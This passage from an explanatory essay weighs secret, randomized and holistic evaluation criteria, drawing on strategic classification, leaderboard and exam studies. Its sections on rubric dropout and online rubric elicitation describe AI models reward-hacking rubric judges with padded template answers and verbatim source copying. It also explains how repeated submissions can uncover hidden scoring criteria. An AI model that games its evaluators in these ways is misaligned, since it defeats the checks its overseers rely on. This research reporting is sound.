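That worked because families knew the mark. Suppose the school hides it and families guess 120. A family with 60 books buys 60 more, stops at 120 and fails. If families guess 170 instead, those with 50 to 69 books think the mark is out of reach, buy nothing and also fail. The school wanted all these families, and they would have got in had they known the mark.

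Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity. They measured it using 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending website. In their simulation, a lender used a rule designed to account for gaming by borrowers who knew it. The researchers then hid the rule, so borrowers had to infer it from examples of other people's results.

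Hiding the rule lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when borrowers had few examples to learn from, and by about 4 points when each had 4,096. When examples were scarce, the lender rejected under the hidden rule roughly half of the qualified borrowers it would have approved under a disclosed one. One borrower in the simulation would have got a loan if she had left her application alone. She changed it because most of the people she could learn from had been refused, and she was refused too.

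The borrowers' responses were simulated, and the lender assumed that borrowers would behave as if they knew the rule. Hiding a rule improves accuracy in some cases. A lender could allow for borrowers' mistaken beliefs about the rule if it could predict them, but hiding the rule makes those beliefs harder to predict.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies an evaluator that revises its rule as applicants arrive. Applicants cannot see the current rule, so they respond to an average of past ones, much as students look up last year's admission cutoffs. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how slowly old rules fade from this average. In some worst cases, secrecy multiplies the evaluator's mistakes by roughly 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is ten if γ is 0.9. In others, the multiplier is the number of kinds of applicant who can make themselves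 look the same. AI probably increases that number, since strong and weak applicants can now submit similar text. Typical losses may be much smaller.

### A field experiment in Kenya

These models lead to different conclusions about whether secrecy helps, so evidence from real people matters. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They built an app that recorded how participants used their phones, as Kenyan lenders do to decide who gets a loan. Each week the app offered participants money, for example up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it predicted from their phone use that they had a high income.

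Some participants learned only what the app was trying to guess, while others also saw the formula. One example in the researchers' online appendix (2026) starts at 200 shillings, subtracts 1 for every ten texts sent and 1 for every ten texts sent or received in the evening, and adds 5 for every ten calls made. Participants who saw the formula also had a calculator that showed how changing their behavior would affect their pay.

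The researchers compared ordinary formulas with ones designed to withstand manipulation. To build the second kind, they first paid people random amounts to change single behaviors and measured the response. Their model is:

observed behavior = natural behavior + (payment per action ÷ cost of manipulation)

The estimated cost was 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. Under this model, paying one cent per action produces about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls. The researchers then computed the weights that would give the most accurate payments after people had responded to them. In the formula for income, this reduced the weight on sending texts by almost three-quarters and the weight on making calls by about an eighth. To imitate what people would discover over time, the researchers also held focus groups on how to manipulate each behavior and discussed the methods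 with participants, according to an earlier version of the paper (2020).

The next table gives the typical payment error, in dollars, across all the traits the app tried to guess. The average payment was $3.96 under the disclosed ordinary formulas and $3.54 under the disclosed resistant formulas.

| | Ordinary formula | Manipulation-resistant formula |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behavior | 3.66 | 3.74 |
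| Reward, formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Reward, formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary formula increased the error by 23%. Switching to a resistant formula and disclosing it increased the error by 9.3%, so better design avoided more than half of that increase. Secrecy still gave the most accurate payments. The resistant formula's error was about 11% higher when it was disclosed than when it was hidden.

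Participants who did not know the formula often guessed wrong. Across all formulas, 61% of the estimated changes in behavior went against what the app rewarded, compared with about 25% when participants knew it. This resembles the confusion in Ghalme and colleagues' simulation, but here it did little harm to accuracy.

The experiment favored secrecy in one respect. Participants faced a new challenge every week, and nobody received a hidden challenge after seeing the formula for the same trait, so they had little chance to work out the hidden formulas. Phone use also explained less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so most of the formulas' error had nothing to do with gaming.

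A funder could apply the same method to a rubric by giving less weight to whatever applicants can most easily fake. But if a chatbot can write everything in a proposal, the method would give little weight to any of the text.

### How secrets leak

Outside an experiment, people share what they learn. Volunteers in Germany donated their credit records to help reconstruct the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. Björkegren and colleagues repeat a news report about a swindler who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's decisions, then took $30,000 in one day.

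Every score an evaluator returns reveals a little of what the evaluator has hidden. The clearest evidence comes from machine-learning contests, where contestants predict answers that the organizers keep secret. Suppose there are 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant who knows nothing submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. Each set scores close to 50%. She keeps the sets that score above 50%, reverses the answers in those that score below it, and takes a majority vote across all of them on each question. The combined entry scores about 60% on these questions but would still score about 50% on new ones.

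With 100 submissions, the same trick produces a score of about 53%. The false gain grows roughly with the square root of the number of submissions, so a hundred times as many submissions can make it about ten times as large, until the score nears its maximum. An AI agent can submit variants and analyze the replies without tiring, so it can quickly uncover hidden criteria if the evaluator scores unlimited drafts. Comments can reveal more than scores, since a reviewer who writes "no plan for losing access to the data" has disclosed a criterion.

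*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes giving out less information. Its method shows a contestant a new score only if it beats her previous best by a set margin. Otherwise she sees her old score again. If the margin in the example is two percentage points, she will almost certainly see 50% every time, so she cannot pick out the slightly better guesses and combine them.

Their mathematical results compare how the largest error can grow with k submissions and n hidden answers:

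ordinary scoring: error grows like √(k ÷ n)

the Ladder: error grows no faster than (log k ÷ n)^(1/3)

When k rises from 100 to 10,000, the first expression becomes ten times as large, while the second rises by only 26%. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), contestants can accept such limited feedback because they mainly care whether they have improved on their previous best.

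In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed a related method for researchers who repeatedly check results against the same hidden data. If a researcher's result is close to the result on the hidden data, the method returns the researcher's own result. It returns the hidden-data result, with random noise added, only when the two clearly differ.

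The swindler's SIM cards illustrate a weakness of these methods. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the Ladder holds up well against many submissions but may be vulnerable to many accounts. Keeping the error at a given level may require the number of hidden answers to grow in proportion to the number of accounts.

Kaggle, a company that runs such contests, limits how often people can resubmit and splits its hidden answers into two parts. Contestants see their scores on one part during the contest, and Kaggle uses the other for the final ranking. Contestants have often complained that the scores shown during the contest were inflated, but Blum and Hardt found little inflation in real submissions from a contest on photo quality, and the errors were mostly within the range expected from chance. One contest cannot establish how common the problem is, but this one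 suggests that a hidden test can remain reliable in ordinary use when organizers limit resubmissions and most contestants are trying to build something that works.

A grant applicant may get only one score a year, which reveals little about hidden criteria, but a university that submits 200 proposals a year can have AI search 200 sets of scores and comments for patterns. A funder reveals far more if it lets applicants try an automated scoring tool before the deadline. Hiding which AI model does the scoring offers limited protection, because tailoring to one model can also raise scores from another, as Baumann and colleagues found.

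### Newcomers, appeals and the law

Hidden criteria favor people with connections. Former panel members know what the panel wanted, and their colleagues can ask them. A first-time applicant at a small college has nobody to ask, and she also loses guidance that would help her improve her work. In Ghalme and colleagues' simulation, borrowers who could see few other people's results were the most likely to be wrongly refused. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes similar research on how unfair differences between groups can arise when members see results mainly from people like themselves.

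Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to challenge. Someone who knows that a rubric gives 30 points for importance can argue that a reviewer ignored evidence of it. Without the rubric, she can only complain that the result seems wrong, and an outside reviewer cannot easily check whether the panel treated everyone alike.

When a government buys goods or services, the law prohibits much of this secrecy. The EU's 2014 directive on public procurement generally requires buyers to publish their award criteria and the weight of each, or to list the criteria in order of importance if weighting is impossible. In the 2016 case *TNS Dimarso*, the EU's Court of Justice held that buyers do not have to publish their detailed scoring method in advance, provided the method does not change the published criteria or weights. The UK's Procurement Act 2023 requires buyers to describe how they will assess bids and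 to indicate how much each criterion matters. Research grants usually fall outside these procurement rules.

The EU's data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems that make decisions about them. A European funder that let AI reject applications without human review could therefore have to disclose more about how it judges them than it wanted to.

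### What can stay hidden when the aims are public

An evaluator can publish what it values and still hide how it will check for it. Exams have long worked this way, with a public syllabus and secret questions. The Kenyan participants with hidden formulas were in a similar position, because they knew the app was meant to identify high earners but not which behaviors it counted.

| What the evaluator hides | Likely benefit | Main drawback |
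|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Broader effort, if covering a topic requires real work | Newcomers lose guidance, and AI can guess the usual criteria |
| Weights | More balanced effort from people who dislike risk | Applicants may gamble when few can win |
| Winning score | Fewer people stop as soon as they reach it | Good applicants may stop too soon or give up |
| Identity of the AI judge | Harder to test drafts on the same model | Tailoring to a different model may still work |
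| Specific questions or test cases | Applicants must prepare for the whole published aim | Evaluators need new questions once the old ones leak |

Publishing the criteria and weights but keeping the questions secret, as in the last row, avoids most of the unfairness. A funder could announce that applicants must understand the main risks to their projects, give that criterion 20% of the marks, and keep its interview questions secret. It might ask one applicant what she would do if her main data source closed, and another what early result would make her stop the project. Newcomers would know what to prepare for, and rejected applicants could check the published weights. Applicants could still rehearse with a chatbot, but the more possible questions they had to prepare for, the better they would need to understand their own projects.

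The same approach works for things that evaluators can test directly. A buyer of translation software can publish the languages, subjects and accuracy it requires, but keep the test documents secret. Bidders can then raise their scores mainly by making software that translates well. The buyer should return scores only once, because bidders who could resubmit would start to tailor their software to the test.

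## Does changing the criteria from round to round help?

Applicants can prepare most precisely for a rubric that stays the same. A funder could make this harder by changing its criteria every year, drawing a few at random from a longer list, or rewriting them when applicants start to exploit them. There is some evidence about each method, because exam boards change their tests from time to time and AI developers have tried both random selection and constant rewriting.

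### Predictable tests

Jennifer Jennings and Jonathan Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, measured how predictable state tests had become. They analyzed question-level data from three states and matched each question to the published standard it tested. A small number of standards typically accounted for a substantial share of the test points.

Students did better on questions about standards that had made up a larger share of earlier tests. This could be because teachers studied old tests and concentrated on whatever came up most. It could also be because test writers favored standards that are central to the subject, which teachers would spend more time on anyway.

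Jennings and Bearak argue that states could remove the incentive to narrow lessons by randomly choosing which standards to test. Each test could still cover only part of the curriculum, but teachers couldn't use old tests to predict which part. They would have no reason to favor one standard over another, except that some are more important or easier to teach.

The earlier example of the 40 skills shows how this would work. The student had mastered only half of the domain, but she scored 80% on the ten skills her teacher had concentrated on. If the next test draws a new ten at random from all 40, it will include on average only 2.5 of the skills her teacher concentrated on. Her expected score is then 50%, which matches the share of the domain she has mastered.

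However, drawing the skills at random makes a student's score depend on luck. If ten skills are drawn from 40, a student who has mastered half of the 40 will typically score about 14 points above or below 50%. Testing 20 skills would cut this to about 8 points. A state that only wants a school's average can give different students different samples, as England's National Reference Test does with its eight booklets. But a competition has to rank individuals, and two equally good applicants with different strengths may finish far apart because the draw suited one of them.

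### When AI can cover the whole list

Suppose a funder publishes 20 criteria and, after the deadline, draws five at random to score. Tailoring a proposal to one criterion adds four points if the funder draws that criterion and nothing otherwise, so it adds one point on average. An applicant thinks an hour of work is worthwhile if it adds at least one point.

| Time to tailor to one criterion | Funder announces five criteria | Funder draws five from 20 |
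|---|---|---|
| Two hours, by hand | Tailors to 5, gains 20 points | Tailors to none, gains nothing |
| Two minutes, with AI | Tailors to 5, gains 20 points | Tailors to all 20, gains 20 points |

Drawing each round's criteria from a list cuts the average reward for covering each one to a quarter. That is enough to deter someone who would have to spend two hours on each criterion, but not someone who can cover the whole list in 40 minutes. A longer list would not help much, because a chatbot could cover 100 criteria in less than four hours.

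The same calculation applies to real improvements, which still take time. An applicant who could add four points under one criterion by spending three hours checking her data would do it if the funder had announced that criterion, but not for a one-in-four chance that it would be selected. Random selection can therefore discourage useful work without discouraging tailoring that takes little time. It is less likely to discourage work that improves a proposal in many ways at once. A pilot study that raised the marks under eight of the 20 criteria would still add eight points on average.

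A page limit makes the draw more effective. If an applicant has room to address only eight criteria, the funder will on average draw two of them, and tailoring gains her eight points instead of 20. Luck partly determines which applicants benefit.

Random selection also cannot reward anything missing from the list. If none of the 20 criteria concerns originality, an unoriginal proposal loses no points, whichever criteria are drawn. Random draws from the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied would still give little weight to avoiding errors.

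### What happens when an exam changes

When a testing program introduces a new exam, scores usually drop and then climb as teachers and students get used to it. On a graph, repeated changes look like the teeth of a saw, so researchers call this the sawtooth effect. The urban district that changed its mathematics test in 1987 is one example. *Comparing State and District Test Results to National Norms* (Linn, Graue and Sanders, 1990) reports another, in which average state scores in reading and mathematics did not return to their old level until the fourth year of a new test.

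Sawchuk (2009), in *Study Disputes 'Plateau Effect' in Test Scores*, reported on a study that found early gains followed by a plateau in some states but not across the country. Koretz had therefore overstated the pattern in 2000, when he told Education Week that fast early gains, followed by a few flat years and a slow decline, were "pretty much universal".

The most detailed estimates come from England. Ofqual's *An investigation into the 'Sawtooth Effect' in GCSE and AS/A level assessments* (2016) covered more than 1,100 units of AS and A levels, which students take at about 17 and 18, and about 450 units of GCSEs. Exam boards had introduced new versions of most of these exams in 2010 and 2011.

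English exam boards hold grades steady, so researchers could not measure improvement from grades alone. The boards use students' earlier results to predict how many should get each grade, then set the required marks so that roughly that many do. If later students earn more marks than earlier ones with similar past results, the required marks go up. Ofqual therefore used that rise to estimate how much grades would have improved if the requirements had stayed the same.

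| Estimated change in share of students reaching the grade, in percentage points | 2010–11 | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS and A level, grade A | +1.3 | +2.9 | +1.5 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| GCSE, grade A | – | +2.9 | +1.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| GCSE, grade C | – | +4.2 | +2.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Across all grades, Ofqual put the average change in required marks at about 2 percentage points a year for the first three years and 0.5 points a year after that. The change varied a lot, and in some subjects the required marks fell. Ofqual also could not measure the initial drop, because the boards had set grades differently before the change.

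Easier exam questions would also push up the required marks. To check for this, Ofqual asked examiners in four subjects to rank students' answers from different years by quality. According to *Investigation into the Sawtooth Effect in GCSEs, AS and A levels*, Ofqual's summary of the research, the rankings generally matched the changes in required marks. This suggests that students' answers probably did get better. But the examiners were judging exam answers, so their rankings are not evidence that students knew more of the subject beyond what the exam tested.

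Some of the improvement may have been real learning. *GCSEs 2021*, an explainer from the British education magazine Tes, attributes the initial drop to teachers' inexperience with the new content and a shortage of teaching materials. Students whose teachers are still learning the course may actually know less. Later students have better-prepared teachers, but they also have more past papers and sample answers to copy. The size of the drop therefore does not measure how inflated the old scores were.

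The US exam for certified public accountants separates the two explanations better, because its format changed while its content stayed almost the same. *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* (Neal, 2013) looks at the exam's regulation section, where the pass rate rose from just over 40% in 2005 to more than 50% in 2010. In 2011, the organization that runs the exam changed the computer simulations and question formats, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth. It partly recovered in 2012.

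The exam's owners said the passing standard was constant and that a higher pass rate meant better-prepared candidates. Neal thinks the candidates had become better prepared for the old format. One coaching company soon advertised practice software that "mirrored exactly the new exam's functionality". Some well-prepared candidates may also have hurried to take the exam before it changed, which would have left a weaker group for 2011. But that would not explain why the pass rate had climbed for five years.

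In these cases, people took one to four years to adapt to a changed exam. But a grant applicant with a chatbot can adapt to a newly published rubric in an afternoon, so a funder that announces different criteria each year gains very little.

Changing the criteria may also treat people unfairly. English exam boards adjust grades after a reform because, as *What is the Sawtooth Effect?* explains, the first students to take a new exam are not to blame for doing worse. A funder that ranks applicants within a single round doesn't need this adjustment, since everyone faces the same new rubric. But an applicant who has spent a year revising a rejected proposal to address reviewers' comments may find that the criteria she worked on no longer count.

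### Ranking people without comparing years

Testing programs keep their exams predictable partly so they can compare results from one year to the next. In Neal's example, fifth graders in Chicago take one completely new mathematics test in 2011 and another in 2012, and the second group scores higher. The second group may have been better at mathematics, or its test may have been easier, and there is no way to tell which from the results.

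Programs solve this by repeating questions or by trying them out on other students first. Often at least a fifth of a test's questions come from the previous year. A standard guide recommends that the repeated questions be a small version of the whole test, which makes comparisons more accurate but also makes last year's paper ideal for coaching. Test developers also reuse question formats that worked well in trials, and teachers can learn these formats even if they never see a repeated question.

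Neal therefore proposes two systems. One would track what students know from year to year, using an ordinary test with no consequences for teachers. The other would determine teachers' rewards, using tests that avoid repeated questions and familiar formats and that rank students without placing their scores on a common scale across years.

Ranks are enough to judge teachers because students can compete with others who started at the same level. For example, if a student finishes ahead of 70% of the students who had similar scores the year before, her teacher could get 70 points. The teacher's final result would be the average of these points over her class. Nobody would need to know whether this year's test was harder than last year's.

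The economist Eric Hanushek had suggested a simpler solution, a bank of questions so large and varied that teaching to the test would amount to teaching well. Each year's test would be drawn at random from the bank. Neal replies that whether this would work depends on how people write the questions. If they follow strict guidelines and keep only questions that perform well in trials, coaching companies will soon work out the guidelines. If they experiment freely and hold no trials, there is little to coach for, but the program can no longer compare results across years. The rankings may also be less reliable.

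Neal accepts that loss because a teacher's result is an average over many students. Averaging the scores of a class of 25 cuts independent errors to a fifth. A grant applicant usually has one proposal, so the errors in her score do not average out. Neal's design is therefore better suited to judging schools, or universities that submit many proposals, than to choosing between individuals.

Changing the criteria is also easier for a competition than for a school system in another respect. A funder that supports the best 20 proposals in each round needs only a ranking, so it can still choose winners after the criteria change. However, it can no longer use a fixed pass mark or report whether proposals are improving. To track improvement, it could copy Neal's separation and re-mark samples from several years against one fixed, unpublished list, as in the audit described earlier.

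### Leaving out criteria at random during training

The AI paper *Rubric Dropout*, by Yang and colleagues, tested random selection directly. Its base runs showed the usual rise and fall in quality. The other runs differed only in that the program left out a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three. It scored all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria so that their scores could be compared.

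The table gives results for the largest model trained, which had 8 billion parameters. A stronger judge that had no influence on training scored the model's answers to separate benchmark questions against complete rubrics.

| Share of criteria left out | Science: best score | Science: average late in training | Medicine: best score | Medicine: average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 31.2 | 28.2 |
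| About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 31.5 | 30.1 |

Leaving out criteria made little difference to the best score each model reached, but it slowed the decline afterwards. In science, quality fell 16.4 points from its peak when the program left out half the criteria, compared with 21.5 points when it used them all. The advantage lasted with longer training, so the method did more than delay the same collapse by a few hundred steps. In medicine, leaving out 60% of the criteria gave a late average of 27.7, slightly worse than with the full rubrics, probably because the few remaining criteria no longer represented a good answer.

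The improvement was largest where answers needed real content. By step 600 in science, the model trained on full rubrics met 42% of the criteria that asked for comparisons, while the model trained with half the criteria left out met 56%. Late in training, all of the full-rubric model's answers ran to the maximum length and consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Such a template can satisfy a criterion like "well-organized" on every question. If that criterion is often missing, training rewards the template less reliably.

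Randomly omitting criteria changes how steady an answer's advantage is, but not which answers score highest on average. Suppose one answer beats its rivals by six points on a single criterion, and another beats them by one point on each of six criteria. If the program leaves out each criterion at random half the time, both lead by three points on average, but the first answer's lead is either six points or zero, a standard deviation of 3, while the second's has a standard deviation of only about 1.2. Training makes slower progress when rewards are erratic, so the model should learn the narrow trick more slowly than the broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition, and their experiments do not establish that it is the cause.

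Even if the intuition is right, it does not carry over well to grant applications. Like the second answer, a proposal that a chatbot has tailored to all 20 criteria gains a little on each, so its score would hardly vary with the draw. The applicant also submits only once, so an erratic reward cannot slow her learning.

Leaving out criteria at random works less well when a rubric repeats them. One medical rubric in the study, for a question about the age at which children usually get a common elbow injury, has several criteria that require the same age range in different words. If a rubric has three versions of one requirement and the program leaves out each with a probability of 50%, it leaves out all three only 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). In the other 87.5% of steps, the model still gets some credit for meeting that requirement.

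Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and left out whole groups, so that the requirement disappeared about half the time. This raised quality in the later rounds by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points at all three model sizes and in both subjects.

A funder that draws criteria at random needs to check its list for criteria that overlap. If a list of 20 includes "clear milestones", "realistic timetable" and "detailed work plan", one paragraph may satisfy all three. A draw of five has about a 60% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 25% for a criterion that overlaps with no others.

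Nearly all of these results come from one training run per setting, and all the models belong to one family. The stronger judge can also be wrong. The 7-point difference in science is large and fits the pattern at other model sizes, but the differences of one or two points in medicine could be partly due to chance.

### Rewriting the rubric during training

Another approach, unlike random omission, adds new criteria as the model finds ways around the existing ones. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, started with rubrics written by people. At each training step, a second AI model compared answers from the model in training with answers from an earlier version of it. The second model turned differences that the rubric did not cover into new criteria, about eight for each question.

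In one example, a rubric on how to detect carbon dioxide gives full marks to any answer that mentions limewater turning milky, even if the answer adds an irrelevant remark about solubility. Comparing that answer with one that omits the remark can reveal the padding, and the new criteria included warnings against listing too much or being needlessly specific.

The next table shows how often an AI judge preferred each model's answers to those of a reference model on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests. The last column adjusts for length, because AI judges tend to favor long answers.

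| Training | Preferred | Preferred, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, plus a fixed list of general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| The same, plus new criteria from comparisons with the previous version | 55.0% | 30.4% |
| The same, plus new criteria from comparisons with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |

Most of the rise from 46.4% to 55.0% disappears after the adjustment. Changing the criteria then improves on the human-written rubrics by two or three points, and on a fixed list of general requirements by about one point at most. The new criteria also raised accuracy slightly on difficult science questions, from 36.2% to 38.1%. These questions have known answers, so that gain cannot come from pleasing a judge.

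In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used changing rubrics to train a model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. An AI model compared several answers to each question and wrote new criteria that either rewarded useful information in an answer or penalized tricks, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate. The training program dropped any criterion on which all the answers scored the same and kept those on which scores differed most.

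Without the new criteria, the model's average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap grew as training continued. This benefit is modest compared with that of reinforcement learning as a whole, which, with the new criteria included, raised the model's average over four benchmarks by nearly 12 points.

The way the DR Tulu program selected criteria may have reduced the benefit. Yang and colleagues tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which answers differ most, and late in training it did worse than an unchanged rubric (27.0 against 28.2 in medicine). They suspect that these are often the criteria the model is learning to exploit. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the DR Tulu program also wrote new criteria and could penalize tricks it detected.

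In both rewriting methods, an AI model writes the new criteria after seeing the answers and before the judge scores them, so the model in training cannot respond until the next step. A funder that did this would judge applicants on criteria they could not have known, and reviewers could write criteria to suit proposals they already liked. The procurement rules described earlier would generally forbid this for public contracts. If the funder instead publishes the new criteria for the next round, applicants can tailor their proposals to them.

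A funder can still copy the simplest part of the DR Tulu method by removing points that no longer distinguish between proposals. If every applicant now earns full marks for a clear summary because a chatbot wrote it, those marks do not affect the ranking, and the funder can move them to something harder to fake. If a criterion still matters, as with a plan to protect patients' data, the funder can make it a condition of entry that earns no points.

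## Does holistic judgment resist tailoring?

An evaluator that hides or changes its criteria still scores submissions against a list. It could instead ask judges which submissions are best overall. In analytic scoring, judges mark each criterion and add up the marks, while in holistic scoring they give one overall judgment.

The argument for holistic scoring is that a judge without a rubric can penalize faults that a rubric's writers did not foresee. Suppose a rubric gives points for a clear method, a timetable and a budget. A proposal can earn full points even if its method would take five years, its timetable allows two and its budget covers one. A reader who asks only whether the project deserves the money will probably notice the mismatch. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, AI judges preferred the trained model's bloated answers when they used the rubrics, but preferred the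 untrained model's answers when they did not.

The case against holistic judgment is that judges disagree with one another and may mistake long, fluent or familiar writing for good thinking. They are also hard to hold to account, since a rejected applicant can't easily challenge a decision if the panel's only reason is that it liked other proposals better.

### Scoring the same work both ways

One of the most direct comparisons is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 practicing lawyers judged documents for 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as revising a contract clause in a client's favor. For each task, the researchers told an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write excellent, good and intermediate versions, which were meant to differ in qualities such as depth, precision and willingness to take a position.

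For some tasks, a lawyer scored all three versions with a detailed rubric written by legal experts. For others, the lawyer compared the versions in pairs and picked the better document from each pair.

| | Rubric | Picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the better version came out ahead (ties count as half) | 54% | 67% |
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgments | 0.15 | 0.91 |
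| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

When the researchers compared two versions on a single rubric criterion, the versions tied about three-quarters of the time. Rubrics that matched the intended differences more closely might have produced fewer ties.

The better versions were also usually longer. To measure the effect of length, the researchers took 300 more pairs, rewrote the weaker document in each to reverse which one was longer, and had lawyers judge them. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Without that part, the lawyers would have picked the better version about 56% of the time, close to the rubrics' 54%, although length may have helped the rubric scores too. Some of the preference for length may be justified, because a lawyer who considers more exceptions needs more words, but an applicant can also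 use a chatbot to make a document longer without considering more exceptions.

A simpler task, judging students' short answers, gave a clearer result. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023), online workers either sorted the answers into categories or compared them. Comparing raised accuracy from 73% to 86% and agreement between workers from 0.66 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect.

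Rubrics do not guarantee agreement either. In *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), two teachers independently scored 20 student essays with the same rubric. Their agreement ranged from 0.22 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though they never differed by more than one level. AI judges with a rubric agree far more closely. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.92 for panels of two AI judges and for panels of six. However, if the judges all miss the same problem, adding more of them will not expose it.

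Rubric scoring and holistic judgment overlap in practice. Rubric scorers often let their overall impression affect the marks for each criterion, which researchers call a halo effect. Conversely, *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements* describes pilot studies in which judges were supposed to compare whole exam scripts but mostly went question by question and relied on the mark scheme's requirements. Judges who know a rubric well may therefore keep rewarding submissions tailored to it after the evaluator stops using it.

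### Turning choices into a scale

Comparative judgment is a form of holistic scoring in which judges repeatedly pick the better of two pieces, and a statistical model turns their choices into scores. It rests on psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 argument that people are more consistent when they compare things than when they rate them one at a time. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, give the example that people's guesses of an object's weight vary, but they agree on which of two objects is heavier.

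The usual model, called Bradley–Terry, gives each piece a score. If essay A's score is a and essay B's is b, then:

chance that a judge prefers A to B = e^(a − b) ÷ (1 + e^(a − b))

Suppose judges prefer A to B in three comparisons out of four. The formula gives 75% when a is about 1.1 higher than b, so the model puts A 1.1 points above B. If judges also prefer B to C three times out of four, C goes 1.1 points below B and 2.2 below A. The model then predicts that a judge would prefer A to C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. With many essays and some inconsistent choices, a computer finds the scores that make the judges' actual choices most likely.

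Judges need to compare only a small share of the possible pairs, because the model can work out the rest. A set of 1,000 essays has 499,500 possible pairs, but a common rule is to collect ten comparisons for every essay, or 10,000 in all. Since each comparison involves two essays, each essay appears in about 20. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalyzed 101 sets of judgments and concluded that ten comparisons per piece are generally enough. An earlier review of 49 assessments, *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (2019), found that each piece had to appear in 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and in 26 to 37 for 0.90.

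Across the 101 sets, median reliability was 0.91 on the standard measure, but only 0.79 when Kinnear and colleagues split the judges at random into two groups and correlated the groups' scores. The lower figure understates reliability because each group made only half the comparisons. But earlier research found that the standard measure exaggerates reliability when a program chooses closely matched pairs as judging goes on, which some programs do to save time.

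Even high reliability shows only that judges agree. Some advocates argue that comparative judgment is inherently valid because experts do the judging. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* disputes this and calls the published justifications for the method incomplete and inconsistent.

### Comparing essays or pooling judges?

Comparative judgment also differs from ordinary marking in that several people judge each piece. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, help separate the effects of these two differences. They used GCSE English essays, which a single marker normally scores with a detailed mark scheme.

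Experienced markers tried three alternatives on 150 essays each: comparative judgment, rank ordering, and "levels-only" marking. In rank ordering, they sorted packs of ten essays from best to worst. In levels-only marking, they kept the two published criteria but chose only a broad level for each, not an exact mark within it. The last column of the table shows how well the scores correlated with the same students' marks for a similar essay in another exam.

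| Method | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One marker, detailed scheme | 149 | 0.50–0.73 (from other studies) | 0.60–0.64 |
| Levels only, three markers | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Rank ordering, each essay in three packs | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Comparative judgment, each essay in 4 pairs | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Comparative judgment, each essay in 10 pairs | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
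| Comparative judgment, each essay in about 19 pairs | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

On the essays used for comparative judgment, a single marker's scores correlated at 0.64 with the other essay. Comparative judgment slightly exceeded this once each essay appeared in six pairs, which took 183 hours, but it needed ten pairs per essay and about twice the single marker's time to reach 0.71. Three markers with a simplified rubric reached 0.71 in about half the time comparative judgment needed. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from pooling several opinions, which an evaluator can do without giving up its criteria. The evidence is tentative because the researchers used different essays for each method and measured reliability in different ways. The three alternatives also did not differ significantly in the last column.

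The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* saved time because each document appeared in only two pairs. No More Marking, a company that runs comparative judgment for schools, also says its method is faster. It assumes that a teacher needs two hours to mark 30 essays with a rubric, and says comparative judgment takes one hour, or six minutes if AI makes 90% of the comparisons. Its figures imply that each essay appears in 20 pairs, so without AI teachers would make 300 comparisons in an hour, or one every 12 seconds. Walland and Benton's markers took more than three and a half minutes per pair. Twelve seconds is hardly enough to check an argument, though it may be enough to tell a strong short piece from a weak one.

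### How much do grant reviewers agree?

Grant proposals are longer than school essays and have specialist reviewers, but the reviewers' judgments are noisier. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, studied 2,267 applications to Britain's research councils for social science and for engineering and physical sciences. The review criteria were published, but each reviewer gave a proposal a single score from 1 to 6. On average, two reviewers' scores for the same proposals correlated at only 0.24.

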